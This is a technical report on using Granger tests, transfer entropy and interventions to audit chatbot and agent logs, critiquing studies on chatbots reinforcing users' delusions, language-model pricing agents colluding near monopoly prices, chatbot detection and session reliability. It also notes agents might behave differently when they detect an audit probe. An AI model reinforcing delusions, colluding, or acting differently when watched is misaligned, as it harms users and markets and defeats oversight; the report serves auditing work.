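where $u_t$ is the number of delusional messages that the chatbot has sent since the user's previous message. The total starts at zero in each conversation, grows with every delusional message, and shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda}$ each time the user writes. A second total follows the user's own earlier delusional messages. Both go into a logistic regression:

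$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{chatbot}}\,z_t^{\text{chatbot}} + \beta_{\text{user}}\,z_t^{\text{user}}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that the user's next message endorses a delusion. A matching pair of equations predicts the chatbot's messages. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ vary by participant, while the decay rates are the same for everyone.

One delusional message therefore adds $\beta e^{-\lambda k}$ to the log-odds that the $k$-th message the other side writes afterwards is delusional. This influence has a half-life of $\ln 2/\lambda$ turns.

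This approach covers distant lags with few parameters, but it assumes that an influence can only fade, so it would fit a delayed effect badly. The totals also return to zero at the start of each conversation, so the model leaves out anything a chatbot remembers from earlier conversations.

### The four paths

Mehta and colleagues tested the chatbot's influence on the user by fitting the model with and without that influence. The full model has three extra parameters for the influence: its average strength, how much that strength varies between people, and its rate of decay. The log-likelihood is −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the smaller one, which gives a test statistic of 2,988.49. If the chatbot's messages didn't help the forecast, the statistic would exceed 7.81 about 5% of the time.

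However, the gain in log-likelihood averages only about 0.008 nats per message over the 180,921 user messages. If all we know is that 15.3% of user messages are delusional, the uncertainty about each label is 0.43 nats.

This test also concerns how a chatbot's outputs influence the user's later inputs. An auditor of the chatbot would want to know how the user's inputs influence the chatbot's later outputs. The study estimates that influence but doesn't compare models with and without that path. The table shows the average strength and decay of all four paths, and two columns calculated from them.

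| Path | $\beta$ | $\lambda$ | Half-life (turns) | Added to the next message's log-odds | Sum over all later messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 4.0 |
| User to themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.0 |

The coefficient of 5.68 overstates users' influence on the chatbot, because the effect has already decayed to $5.68 \times e^{-1.51} = 1.25$ by the chatbot's next message. For a typical participant, a delusional message from the user raises the chance that the chatbot's next message is delusional from 7% to 21%. A delusional message from the chatbot raises the chance that the user's next message is delusional from 5% to 8%.

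Mehta and colleagues conclude that users have a strong but brief influence on chatbots, and that chatbots have a longer-lasting one on users. The two curves cross where

$$5.68\,e^{-1.51k} = 1.25\,e^{-0.86k}, \qquad k = \frac{\ln(5.68/1.25)}{1.51 - 0.86} \approx 2.3.$$

The user's influence is larger than the chatbot's for the first two messages and smaller from the third. By then both influences are small, with the chatbot's message raising the odds by about 10% and the user's by about 6%.

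The user's summed effect on the chatbot includes the effect of the prompt that the chatbot is answering, which accounts for 78% of the total. The prompt before it adds only 0.28 to the log-odds. Most of the user's apparently strong influence is therefore an ordinary response to the current input, and the evidence for dependence on earlier prompts is much weaker.

The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence. Averaged over all chatbot messages, they added 1.09 to the log-odds, and no other path averaged more than 0.39. In about a quarter of chatbot messages they added more than 2, which multiplies the odds by at least 7.4. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps a delusion going after the user has started it. This is plausible because a chatbot usually receives its own earlier answers as part of the conversation. But the estimate for the chatbot might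 include some of the user's influence. The model uses a single decay rate for both the sharp response to the current prompt and any slower response to older ones. If the user's influence lasts longer than that rate allows, the remainder can be misattributed to the chatbot's earlier messages, which tend to be delusional when the user's are.

### Labels, conversations and volunteers

The labelling model received each message together with the three before it. For a user's message, these are normally the chatbot's last two replies and the user's previous message. Some context is necessary, because "I knew it!" endorses a delusion only if the chatbot has just claimed to be conscious. But a user might answer such a claim with "OK, what next?", and the labelling model might mark that reply as delusional because of the chatbot's claim. The labels on the two messages would then be related even though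 the user had endorsed nothing.

Such errors would appear at the lags where the influence between user and chatbot is concentrated. According to the fitted decay rates, the other side's two most recent messages account for 82% of the chatbot's summed influence on the user and 95% of the user's on the chatbot, and the labelling model received both messages. Each side's influence on itself is less exposed to these errors, because the labelling model received only one earlier message from the same side, which accounts for about a quarter of that influence.

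Mehta and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the labels contain errors and that their model treats them as exact. They don't discuss dependence created by the shared context. Relabelling a sample with preceding messages from a different conversation would be one way to check for it. If the labels of the real neighbours still predicted the new labels, the shared context could not be the reason.

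Differences between conversations could account for some of the persistence. The model includes a separate baseline rate of delusional messages for each participant, but not for each conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of someone's conversations are about recipes and half are about the chatbot's soul, and that 2% of messages are delusional in the recipe conversations and 40% in the others. Even if no message influences any other, the next message in a conversation will be delusional 38% of the time after a delusional message and 16% of the time after a normal one, because the previous message is evidence of which kind of conversation it is.

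The participants selected themselves, most because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. People who ignored a chatbot's delusional claims had little reason to join a support group, so these logs probably show stronger dependence than a random sample would. Mehta and colleagues say their findings hold only for this dataset. With 19 people, they also have little information about how much the influences vary between people.

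In these logs, the chatbot's delusional messages help predict the user's, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict, unless the labels account for the result. We don't know whether the users would have been less delusional with a more sceptical chatbot. The researchers consider an experiment on this unethical because it would mean provoking delusions. That objection doesn't apply to testing the influence on the chatbot, because someone with the transcripts could replay a conversation without the earlier delusional messages and put nobody at risk. But the researchers plan to release only the labels, so outsiders won't be able to do this.

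### Pricing agents and their rivals

Simulations are easier to interpret than donated chats because they can log everything each agent received. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had language models set prices for two or three competing firms over 300 rounds. In each round, an agent received its own last price, its rivals' last prices and its cumulative profit, reasoned in writing, and chose a new price. Copies of the same model ran all the firms in a market. The study tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

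Lee and Park asked whether a regulator could detect collusion by reading the agents' reasoning. They scored collusion by profit. A score of 0 means the firms earn what they would if each chose its best price given the others' prices, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly. With two firms, those profits correspond to prices of about 1.47 and 1.92. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.98 with two firms and 0.36 with three, while GPT-5 averaged 0.56 and 0.27. Most of the smaller open models had negative scores, which means they undercut one another until prices fell below the competitive level.

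Lee and Park drew a graph for each run to compare the agents' reasoning with their behaviour. They drew an arrow from one series to another wherever a Granger test with up to five lags gave a p-value below 0.05. For markets with two firms, the series were prices, demand and profits, and they also used PCMCI+.

PCMCI+, which Jakob Runge published in 2020, is designed to remove indirect links. Suppose firm B copies firm A's last price and firm C copies firm B's. Firm A's price from two rounds ago then predicts firm C's price, and a Granger test on that pair alone will find a link, although C never responds to A. PCMCI+ avoids this in two stages:

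1. For each series, it searches for the past values that still help predict it when other past values are held fixed, and discards the rest. For firm C, this leaves B's last price.
2. It tests each possible link while holding fixed the values selected for both series. With B's last price held fixed, A's earlier price says nothing more about C's, and the link disappears.

Controlling for the past of both series also reduces false alarms when prices change slowly. For linear relationships, the test uses partial correlation, the correlation left after subtracting what the fixed values predict. Lee and Park used a more flexible test for nonlinear relationships. The plus sign in PCMCI+ marks a version that can also find links within a single time step. Like the Granger test, PCMCI+ can't rule out a common cause that is missing from the data.

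Lee and Park report that the two methods agreed for most pairs of series. But they kept every arrow that either method found, so their results include the false alarms of both. Keeping only the arrows that both methods found would have been more cautious.

For markets with three firms, Lee and Park tested each of the six ordered pairs of prices separately instead of using PCMCI+. All six arrows were significant in five of GPT-5's six runs, but in none of the other models' runs. In 26 of the 48 runs, they found what they call a star, in which one firm's prices predict those of the other two, although they also use that name for a network with a single arrow. Three runs, all with Llama-3.1 8B, had no arrows.

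Several of these arrows could be misleading. Pairwise tests can't distinguish direct links from indirect ones, so some arrows in GPT-5's complete networks may represent indirect links. Lee and Park also describe no correction for multiple tests, and without one, six independent tests have a 26% chance of producing at least one false arrow.

Lee and Park argue that hidden common causes are much less of a problem here than in real markets, because the simulation has no unobserved shocks or private information. But the firms in each market share a model. If that model tends to start high and then cut its price every round, all the prices will fall together, and each may seem to predict the others even if no agent responds to its rivals. Some prices did drift. In a representative run, Llama-3.1 8B's prices fell steadily to below cost, and a run with GPT-5 had a price war in the middle. Lee and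 Park don't describe checking whether the prices were stationary.

The shared model also makes one-way arrows hard to interpret. If firm A's prices predict firm B's but not the reverse, the difference must come from chance or from the particular prices in that run. B's agent can't be more responsive than A's, because both are the same model with the same instructions.

A missing arrow may be the most misleading result. In a representative run with three firms, Sonnet 4.5's prices settled near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and stayed there. A price that hardly moves can't help predict anything. Each agent might still respond sharply if a rival cut its price, and the prospect of that response may keep prices high, but the log contains no example of the response while nobody cuts. Lee and Park nevertheless judge an agent's reasoning against the arrows. In one of Sonnet 4.5's runs, the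 agents' reasoning mentioned every rival but the Granger tests found only one arrow, and Lee and Park counted the other five links as mismatches.

The researchers could have settled this with a small experiment. The rivals' last prices were in the prompt, so the researchers could have changed one of them from 1.90 to 1.50, left everything else alone, and compared the agent's next price over repeated runs. Fifty runs with each price would take 100 requests, compared with 600 for a single market with two firms. Lee and Park suggest a similar test for future work, which they call counterfactual probing, and warn that an agent might behave differently if it detects the probe.

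In half of the runs, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt reminding the agent that a lower price may attract customers from its competitor. With two firms, this lowered the average score of Qwen-2.5 14B, an open model, from 0.25 to −0.84. This comparison is evidence that the sentence had an effect, because the researchers chose which runs got it. The arrows are evidence that past prices help predict later ones in these markets, but they do not show how an agent would respond to a price that its rivals never charged.

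### Telling chatbots from people

*ChatbotID* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses Granger tests to identify which conversations involve a chatbot. It starts from the idea that two people influence each other's mood, whereas a chatbot follows the user's mood without affecting it.

The first check used sentiment scores for each turn in 200 dialogues from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. When both speakers were human, the Granger tests gave average p-values of 0.04 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. When one speaker was a chatbot, the averages were 0.03 from the user to the chatbot and 0.45 from the chatbot to the user.

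The last figure, 0.45, follows from how Yi and colleagues made the chatbot dialogues. They took conversations between two people, kept one person's lines, and had a language model rewrite the other's. The "users" had written their lines in reply to a human and never saw what the chatbot wrote, so it could not have influenced them. When there is no dependence, p-values average 0.5, so 0.45 is about what a sound test should give. Yi and colleagues had in effect run a good control for the Granger test, but they interpreted the result as a characteristic of chatbots. The result therefore doesn't contradict the finding by Mehta and colleagues that chatbots' messages help predict what real users write next.

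The 0.03 in the other direction is more relevant to an audit, but the regression that predicts the chatbot's sentiment uses only earlier turns. If each turn pairs a user message with the reply to it, as in the paper's notation, the regression omits the message the chatbot is answering. The same result could therefore occur even if the chatbot responds only to that message.

The detector itself is a language model that Yi and colleagues trained on three tasks at once. It learned to classify a dialogue as human or chatbot, to identify faults such as false statements and lapses of logic, and to predict which Granger tests on that dialogue were significant. These tests covered features such as sentiment, length and topic, with up to five lags. The researchers then compared it with existing detectors of machine-written text on four collections of dialogues:

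| Dialogues | ChatbotID accuracy | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog | 82.8% | 78.8% (OUTFOX) |
| PersonaChat | 82.2% | 82.1% (RoBERTa-MPU) |
| MultiWOZ | 87.4% | 84.5% (T5-Sentinel) |
| Taskmaster-1 | 84.6% | 78.7% (RoBERTa-MPU) |

The lead over the best competitor is thus between 0.2 and 5.9 percentage points, much less than the 15.92% improvement in the paper's abstract. The Granger task does seem to help. On DailyDialog, accuracy was 63% with the classification task alone, 71% with the Granger task added, and 80% with all three. On the other collections, the Granger task added between 9 and 14 points. However, the detector may have learned to recognise a slight mismatch between the user's lines and the replies, caused by how the researchers made the dialogues.

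Yi and colleagues answer this objection with a test on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots. ChatbotID was 79.1% accurate there, compared with 78.4% for OUTFOX. They take this as proof that the one-way influence is genuine, but the support is weak because the lead is small and the detector can use many other features of the text. Granger p-values for these conversations would have been more informative, but Yi and colleagues report only the accuracy.

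Short dialogues are another difficulty. A Granger test with five lags estimates 11 coefficients and loses the first five observations, so it needs at least 17 observations per speaker. Many everyday dialogues are shorter than that. On MultiWOZ, accuracy rose from 61% for dialogues of up to five turns to 89% for those of more than 15. This is consistent with the tests needing more data, although longer dialogues give any detector more information.

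The detector's accuracy suggests that patterns of predictive dependence can help sort dialogues by how they were made. It isn't evidence of how much a chatbot affects the people it talks to, because the chatbot couldn't affect them in the training dialogues.

### Reliability over a long session

Whether an answer is correct can also depend on the past. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of test questions, asking all the reasoning questions in one conversation and all the coding questions in another. They looked for runs of good and bad performance.

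They used a hidden Markov model, which assumes the system is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own success rate, and the probability of moving to another state depends only on the current one. If there is only one state, successive answers are independent. For Claude's reasoning questions, the researchers chose three states, with success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%. Each state tended to persist, and the best one continued from one question to the next with a probability of 0.978, so it lasted about 45 questions on average.

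The extra states hardly improved the forecasts. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues fitted the model to the first 70% of the questions and predicted the rest. Using three states instead of one raised the combined log-probability of the remaining results from −72.43 to −72.22. The gain was similarly small for GPT-5.2's coding results, and in the other two cases the one-state model predicted best.

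The researchers conclude that treating answers as independent may make reliability estimates overconfident, because the three-state model gives wider uncertainty intervals. Their own checks suggest that the extra width comes largely from estimating more states, whether or not the answers depend on one another. They shuffled Claude's reasoning results, which destroys any dependence on order, and fitted three states again. If dependence had caused the extra width, the 95% interval for the success rate should have narrowed, but it widened slightly, from 0.218 to 0.228. On simulated results that were independent by design, the three-state model's interval was more than five times as wide as that of a model that assumed independence.

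Even a clear run of failures could have occurred either because the accumulated conversation made the model less reliable or because several hard questions came in a row. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence that context accumulates in this way in real use. To distinguish the two explanations, they could have asked each question again in a new conversation and compared the success rates.

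## Why prediction and causation come apart

A Granger test can be strongly positive for a chatbot whose past inputs have no effect on its answers, and exactly zero for one whose past inputs determine every answer. This is easy to check with small invented systems, because anyone who knows their equations can calculate both the forecast and the effect.

### Prediction without effect

Suppose a chatbot has no memory of its users but reads a news digest that is always a day old. Users write about a story on the day it breaks, and the chatbot mentions it the day after. Let $z_t$ be the amount of news about some subject on day $t$, $x_t$ how much users write about it, and $y_t$ how much the chatbot does:

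$$x_t = z_t + a_t, \qquad y_t = z_{t-1} + b_t.$$

The news $z$ and the noise terms $a$ and $b$ are independent draws with variance 1, and the auditor's log contains only $x$ and $y$.

Yesterday's inputs help to forecast today's answers, because they are a noisy record of the news that the chatbot reads today. The best forecast is $0.5\,x_{t-1}$, with an error variance of 1.5. Without past inputs, the error variance is 2, because yesterday's answers don't help when each day's news is unrelated to the previous day's. The Granger measure is $\ln(2/1.5) = 0.288$, nearly twice the 0.148 of the earlier invented system, where past inputs did affect outputs. With 200 days of data, $F$ would be about 66.

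But $x$ doesn't appear in the equation for $y$. If an auditor paid users to write only about that subject, or to avoid it, the next day's answers wouldn't change. A longer log will make the p-value smaller but won't correct the mistake.

The news is a common cause, and it misleads here because it reaches the users before the chatbot. Arai (2019), in *A new Granger causality measure for eliminating the confounding influence*, reports that in simulations a hidden input creates a false causal direction when it reaches one series later than the other, but not when it reaches both at once. This result applies to hidden inputs that are new at every step. A cause that persists, such as a user's diet, can mislead without any delay, because an old prompt is still evidence of the user's current diet.

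Del Tatto, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems*, found the same problem in a physical simulation. They simulated three variables and calculated transfer entropy from only two of them. The result clearly pointed in one direction, although there was no causal effect in that direction. They showed the error by setting the supposed cause themselves.

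### Effect without prediction

An input can also affect a system's outputs without helping to predict them, as when an instruction never varies. If a company puts "Answer in French" at the start of every conversation, removing it might change every answer. But the log contains no conversation without the instruction, so no regression on the log can estimate its effect.

An input can also vary and still add nothing to the forecast, as with the scripted account that sends the same seven prompts every week. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, discuss a purer case. Two agents exchange a digit, 0 or 1, and each sends back whatever it last received:

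$$y_t = x_{t-1}, \qquad x_t = y_{t-1}.$$

It follows that $y_t = y_{t-2}$, so the output's own past predicts it perfectly and transfer entropy is zero. Yet changing $x_{t-1}$ always changes $y_t$. Janzing and colleagues argue that a measure of causal strength should equal 1 bit when one variable copies a coin flip.

A common cause can hide an effect as well as imitate one. Suppose the chatbot in the news example does see its users' messages, and mentions a story less when they have already covered it:

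$$y_t = z_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-1} + b_t.$$

A busy news day now raises tomorrow's mentions through the digest and lowers them through the users' messages. The covariance between $x_{t-1}$ and $y_t$ is $1 - 0.5 \times 2 = 0$. If the variables are Gaussian, past inputs don't help the forecast, even though each extra unit of input lowers the next output by 0.5. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but partial cancellation doesn't require one and still makes a real effect harder to detect.

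### An effect that averages can't show

In all three of those cases, an experiment that set the inputs and compared average outputs would find the effect. It would find nothing if the output were

$$y_t = x_{t-1} \oplus w_t,$$

where $\oplus$ means exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. Let $x_{t-1}$ be 1 if the user's last message was formal and $y_t$ be 1 if the next answer is. The system flips an unseen fair coin $w_t$ for each answer, then either matches the user's earlier tone or does the opposite.

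Half the answers are formal whether the message before them was formal or informal, so past inputs don't predict outputs in the log. An auditor who sends formal and informal messages at random 10,000 times will also find about 50% formal answers in both groups. To see the effect, the auditor has to run both versions of the message with the same $w_t$, and then the answer changes in every pair.

Whether that is possible depends on what $w$ is. If $w$ is one of the random draws in $u_t$, it is possible only if the service lets the caller fix those draws. If $w$ is a lasting feature of the account because the company is testing two versions of its product, the auditor can compare both histories within the same version. The log is also more useful in that case, since an account's earlier exchanges show which version it has, but the regression needs a term that combines inputs with past outputs.

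Real systems are unlikely to split exactly evenly. If 60% of accounts match the user's tone and 40% do the opposite, switching from an informal to a formal message raises the share of formal answers from 40% to 60%. The average effect is only 20 percentage points, even though the message determines the tone of every answer.

### The user in between

A past input can also affect a later output through the user. In the earlier system, $y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.4\,x_{t-1} + e_t$, the user might react to the previous output, so that $x_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + r_t$, where $r_t$ is independent noise. Raising one input by 1 then raises the next three outputs by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.18. Without the user's reaction, the third increase would be 0.1. The reaction adds 0.08 because the increase in the first output raises a later input, which raises the third output ($0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.4$).

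An ordinary Granger test doesn't show this difference, because the regression coefficient on the last input is 0.4 with or without the reaction. The test concerns the direct effect of the last input, while the figures for later turns are total effects. A chatbot without memory can have a total effect of this kind, as when a user who liked a lentil recipe asks for more like it.

Adding the intermediate step to both forecasts removes the indirect route, as with the firms that copied one another's prices. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2016) makes the same point about transfer entropy. In a chat log, the intermediate steps include the user's later prompts. An auditor should include them to find out what the system itself retained, but leave them out to find out the full consequences of a remark. *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex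 systems* (2015) offers measures of how much intermediate steps contribute, but they require a map of the causal links.

### Missing turns and days

Missing turns can make a real dependence look too weak to detect, or make a false one appear. Suppose a system's answers rotate through three subjects, so that $y_t = 0.9\,y_{t-3}$ plus noise, and the user only repeats the subject of the previous answer, so that $x_t = y_{t-1}$. With the full log and three lags, past inputs don't improve the prediction of $y_t$.

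Suppose the log contains only every second turn. The answer from three turns earlier is missing, but the log still has the prompt from two turns earlier, which copies that answer exactly. If the answers have variance 1, adding that prompt to the predictors cuts the error variance from 0.34 to 0.19. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the user's prompts influence the system's answers, because the log doesn't show that the user is repeating earlier answers.

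Barnett and Seth cite many papers on false links of this kind. They also note that Granger worried that a one-way mechanism could look like feedback if the sampling period was too long. Daily totals make this error likely for a chatbot, because a prompt, its answer and the user's reply usually fall on the same day.

### Effects within one turn

Even a log of every turn has a same-step effect, because each prompt affects the answer to it. This can produce a false positive with no common cause at all. Suppose that some accounts get longer answers than others, and that the chatbot has no memory:

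$$y_t = x_t + h + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the length of the prompt and $h$ is a fixed feature of the account. The three terms on the right are independent, each with variance 1. The auditor puts the current prompt in both forecasts, as recommended earlier, along with the last answer. Adding the last prompt to one forecast still reduces its error variance, from 1.67 to 1.5. The last answer may have been long because its prompt was long or because this account gets long answers, and the last prompt helps the auditor tell which. With one forecast from each of 200 accounts, $F$ is about 22.

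An auditor who chose every prompt at random would get the same false positive, because the test controls for the last answer, which the last prompt helped to produce. Adding more lags reduces the error only slowly. The Granger measure is 0.105 with one past prompt and one past answer, and still 0.067 with ten of each.

Giving each account its own baseline removes the problem in a long log. The delusion study did not give each conversation its own baseline, so its results could still include false links of this kind. If the auditor randomised the prompts, it is simpler to forecast the later answer without using any of the answers in between.

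### Whose information is it?

Transfer entropy detects nonlinear patterns that a linear Granger test misses, but both compare two forecasts. James and colleagues accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty, but argue against interpreting it as information flowing from one series to the other. In their first example, $X$ is a series of fair coin flips and $Y_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$. A chatbot would behave this way if each message told it either to switch languages or to keep the current one, and it obeyed in its next answer. The transfer entropy from the messages to the answers is 1 bit.

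Neither the message "switch" nor the current language helps a forecaster predict the next language without the other. The bit of information comes from both together, and James and colleagues object that transfer entropy credits it entirely to the messages.

Their second example is the XOR case with the coin recorded. Transfer entropy from either source to the output is zero, so it misses a real influence. If the forecaster also conditions on the other source, the transfer entropy from each source rises to 1 bit, although the output contains only 1 bit in total.

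This happens because conditioning on a variable can add information as well as remove it. James and colleagues use a scheme that divides the information two sources provide about an output into four parts: what both provide redundantly, what only the first provides, what only the second provides, and the synergy, which requires both. Conditioning on the output's past removes the redundant part but adds the synergy. The information is all redundant for the agents that echo each other, so transfer entropy is zero, while for the language switch it is all synergy. James and colleagues would count only the part unique to the inputs as information flow, but concede that there is no broadly accepted way to measure it.

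For most audits, the missed influence is a more serious problem than the misplaced credit. In the language example, an auditor who only wants to know whether earlier messages matter still gets the right answer, because changing "switch" to "stay" does change the next language. The misplaced credit matters more to someone who uses transfer entropy to rank several sources.

### Knowing an input and changing it

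Lizier and Prokopenko (2010), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, separate information transfer from causal effect, a distinction that matches the one between predictive and causal dependence. They measure information transfer with transfer entropy, and causal effect with a quantity that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani published in 2008 under the name information flow:

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid do(x)) \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

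This is the mutual information between input and output when someone sets the input at random, with probabilities $p(x)$, and optionally holds other variables fixed. According to *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), it measures the total effect if no other variables are fixed. Holding the intermediate variables fixed makes it measure the direct effect.

Applied to the invented systems (with Gaussian noise where they have noise), the two measures give these values in bits:

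| System | Transfer entropy | Information flow |
|---|---|---|
| Day-old news | 0.21 | 0 |
| Accounts with longer answers | 0.08 | 0 |
| Agents that echo each other | 0 | 1 |
| News, when the chatbot avoids repetition | 0 | 0.16 |
| Unseen coin | 0 | 0, or 1 with the coin held fixed |
| Language switch | 1 | 0, or 1 with the current language held fixed |

Lizier and Prokopenko compared the measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at once by a fixed rule based on their own state and their neighbours'. Under the rule they chose, most of the row settles into a pattern that repeats every four steps, and small disturbances travel across it. In the repeating background, transfer entropy from a cell to its right-hand neighbour almost vanished, because each cell's past already predicted its future. Information flow in the background was about as strong as in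 the disturbances. Averaged over the whole row, transfer entropy was 0.080 bits and information flow was 0.523 bits.

Transfer entropy was also nonzero between cells two places apart. The rule allows no influence between these cells within a single step, and the information flow was correctly zero.

One version of transfer entropy came very close to the causal measure. It averaged 0.521 bits when Lizier and Prokopenko conditioned on the destination's other neighbour and on only one past state of the destination instead of 16. The forecast then used all the direct causes and nothing else. They could choose those variables because they already knew the rule, which a chatbot's auditor is trying to find out.

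Information flow depends on how common each input is. In the vegetarian example, where the remark raises the chance of a meatless plan from 30% to 90%, the flow is 0.30 bits if half of the users make the remark but only 0.011 bits if 1% do. For the instruction that never varies, the flow is zero unless the auditor substitutes other probabilities for the observed ones. Janzing and colleagues discuss using the probabilities that maximize the flow, which would measure potential influence. They prefer to measure actual influence, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate. But auditors often want to know about rare inputs, and the difference in probabilities is easier to interpret. In the vegetarian example, it is 60 percentage points whether half of the users make the remark or 1% do.

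Janzing and colleagues also reject information flow as a general measure of causal strength. One difficulty arises when other variables are held fixed. The definition then lets the input vary only as much as it naturally would under those conditions, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains. If the held variables completely determine the input, the measure is zero however strongly the input affects the output.

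### When a Granger result supports a causal claim

Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, call a series that passes a Granger test only "potentially" causal, and set out what would justify the stronger claim. They compare a system left to itself with one in which someone sets a value, and need three conditions:

1. Setting the input has no connection with anything that happened earlier or with anything else in the same time step.
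2. Given everything relevant up to that moment, later values don't depend on whether someone set the input or it arose naturally.
3. The same is true for the later output when "everything relevant" is reduced to what the log contains.

If all three conditions hold, the auditor can calculate the effect of an input from the log alone. In a linear Gaussian system, the effect of setting an input to $x^*$ is then $x^*$ times the input's coefficient in the forecast. The third condition fails in the news example because a high input is evidence of a busy news day only when it arose naturally, not when an auditor set it.

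*Granger Causality and Dynamic Structural Systems* (White and Lu, 2010) proves a similar result in economics. Given conditional exogeneity, Granger causality holds if and only if a corresponding form of structural causality does. Conditional exogeneity means, roughly, that once the recorded history is known, the unrecorded influences on the output are independent of the past inputs. The unseen coin in the XOR case is independent of the inputs, yet a Granger test doesn't detect their effect on the output. To infer from an effect that the inputs help predict the output, one needs a further restriction on how the unrecorded influences combine with the inputs, for example that they add to the output.

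In ordinary chat logs, the requirement about unrecorded influences is very unlikely to be met. Users' diets, moods, jobs and deadlines affect both what they write today and what they wrote last month, and the log contains only traces of them. These influences reach the chatbot mostly through the current prompt, but the auditor usually controls for a score computed from the prompt, and that score omits details such as the word "tofu".

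Logs of automated agents are more promising. The pricing simulation recorded everything that an agent received, so a regression that included all of it, in the right form, would have no hidden common cause. The regression would still reveal little where prices hardly changed. Lizier and Prokopenko give a similar warning about combinations that never occur. If a short circuit causes a fire only near flammable material, and nobody has observed a short circuit near such material, transfer entropy can't reveal the link.

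The condition about the same time step fails if a prompt and its answer share a step. An auditor can fix this by giving them separate steps, with the prompt first. To estimate the effect of an earlier prompt, the forecast should use only what the log contained when that prompt arrived, which excludes its answer. This also removes the false positive from accounts with longer answers.

Eichler and Didelez also assume stationarity. Analysing each model version separately helps only with updates that the auditor knows about, and companies don't announce every update.

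### Measuring the common cause

The obvious fix is to log the common cause. If the auditor of the day-old-news chatbot records $z$ and includes it in both forecasts, the error variance is 1 with or without past inputs, so the false dependence disappears.

An imperfect record of the news doesn't completely remove the apparent dependence on past inputs. Suppose the auditor counts newspaper articles, and the count equals $z$ plus an error with variance 0.25, so that its correlation with the real news is 0.89. The variance of the prediction error is then 1.2 without past inputs and 1.17 with them. With 200 days of data, $F$ is about 5.6, still above the threshold of 3.89, and with 1,000 days it is about 28. The size of the dependence is therefore more informative than its significance. The Granger measure has fallen from 0.288 to 0.028, which suggests that a better record might remove the rest.

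### Partial Granger measures

Partial Granger causality is meant to remove the influence of hidden causes without measuring them. It forecasts a third recorded series along with the output. If a hidden cause affects both, their forecast errors will be correlated, so the method subtracts the part of the output's error that the third series' error predicts. It then compares the output's remaining error when the forecast includes past inputs and when it doesn't.

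Arai points out that this method removes the wrong correlation. It corrects for a hidden cause shared by the outputs and the third series, but a false link from inputs to outputs comes from a hidden cause shared by the inputs and outputs. The method's test statistic can also be negative, which some researchers consider a serious flaw.

Arai's own version deals with the inputs directly. In this report's notation, it fits

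$$y_t = a\,y_{t-1} + c\,x_{t-1} + \eta\,(x_{t-1} - b\,x_{t-2}) + \omega_t.$$

The bracket contains the part of the last input that the input before it didn't predict. A delayed common cause would appear there, so $\eta$ accounts for its influence and $c$ measures the effect of the input. In Arai's simulations, this removed false links that an ordinary Granger test found.

The method's assumptions fit chat logs poorly. Outputs must not affect later inputs, but users react to answers. The hidden cause must be new at every step, which excludes lasting causes such as diets and moods. If inputs are unrelated from one step to the next, as in the news example, then $b = 0$ and the formula can't separate $c$ from $\eta$. Otherwise, the method separates them by assuming that $x_{t-2}$ has no effect of its own. This assumption is the most awkward one for an audit of memory, because a chatbot that remembers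 what its user said two turns ago violates it.

### Using changes across environments

*Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) presents GRACE, a method that uses logs from several environments, such as sales regions. Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that a real link changes when something interferes with it, so they look for a link that differs in a few environments because somebody altered the mechanism there. The analyst doesn't need to know where that happened. They object to trusting links that stay the same everywhere, as an earlier line of research did, because a link created by a stable hidden cause will stay the same too.

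GRACE splits the forecast in each environment into a part shared by all, a deviation specific to that environment, and an estimated hidden series. A penalty pushes most deviations to zero. In the linear case, the coefficient that an analyst would observe in environment $k$ is

$$a_k = w + \gamma + \Delta_k,$$

where $w$ is the real effect, $\gamma$ the contribution of the hidden cause and $\Delta_k$ the local change. No single environment can separate $w$ from $\gamma$. But if $\gamma$ is the same everywhere, a difference between environments must come from $\Delta_k$, and if interventions only ever alter links that already exist, then $w$ can't be zero.

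Zhang and colleagues prove that this identifies the altered environments when at least one but fewer than half are altered, and the change exceeds a threshold that depends on the penalty. In a simulation with five environments, they cut a coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. The estimate of the shared coefficient was 0.49 with one altered environment, 0.36 with two, and 0.07 with three.

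On synthetic data with a hidden common cause, GRACE ranked every real link above every false one, for a score of 1. An ordinary Granger test scored 0.67 on the linear version, where guessing would score 0.5. However, Zhang and colleagues generated those data from the model that GRACE assumes. On a simulated chemical plant with one variable hidden, GRACE scored 0.81 and the next best method scored 0.75.

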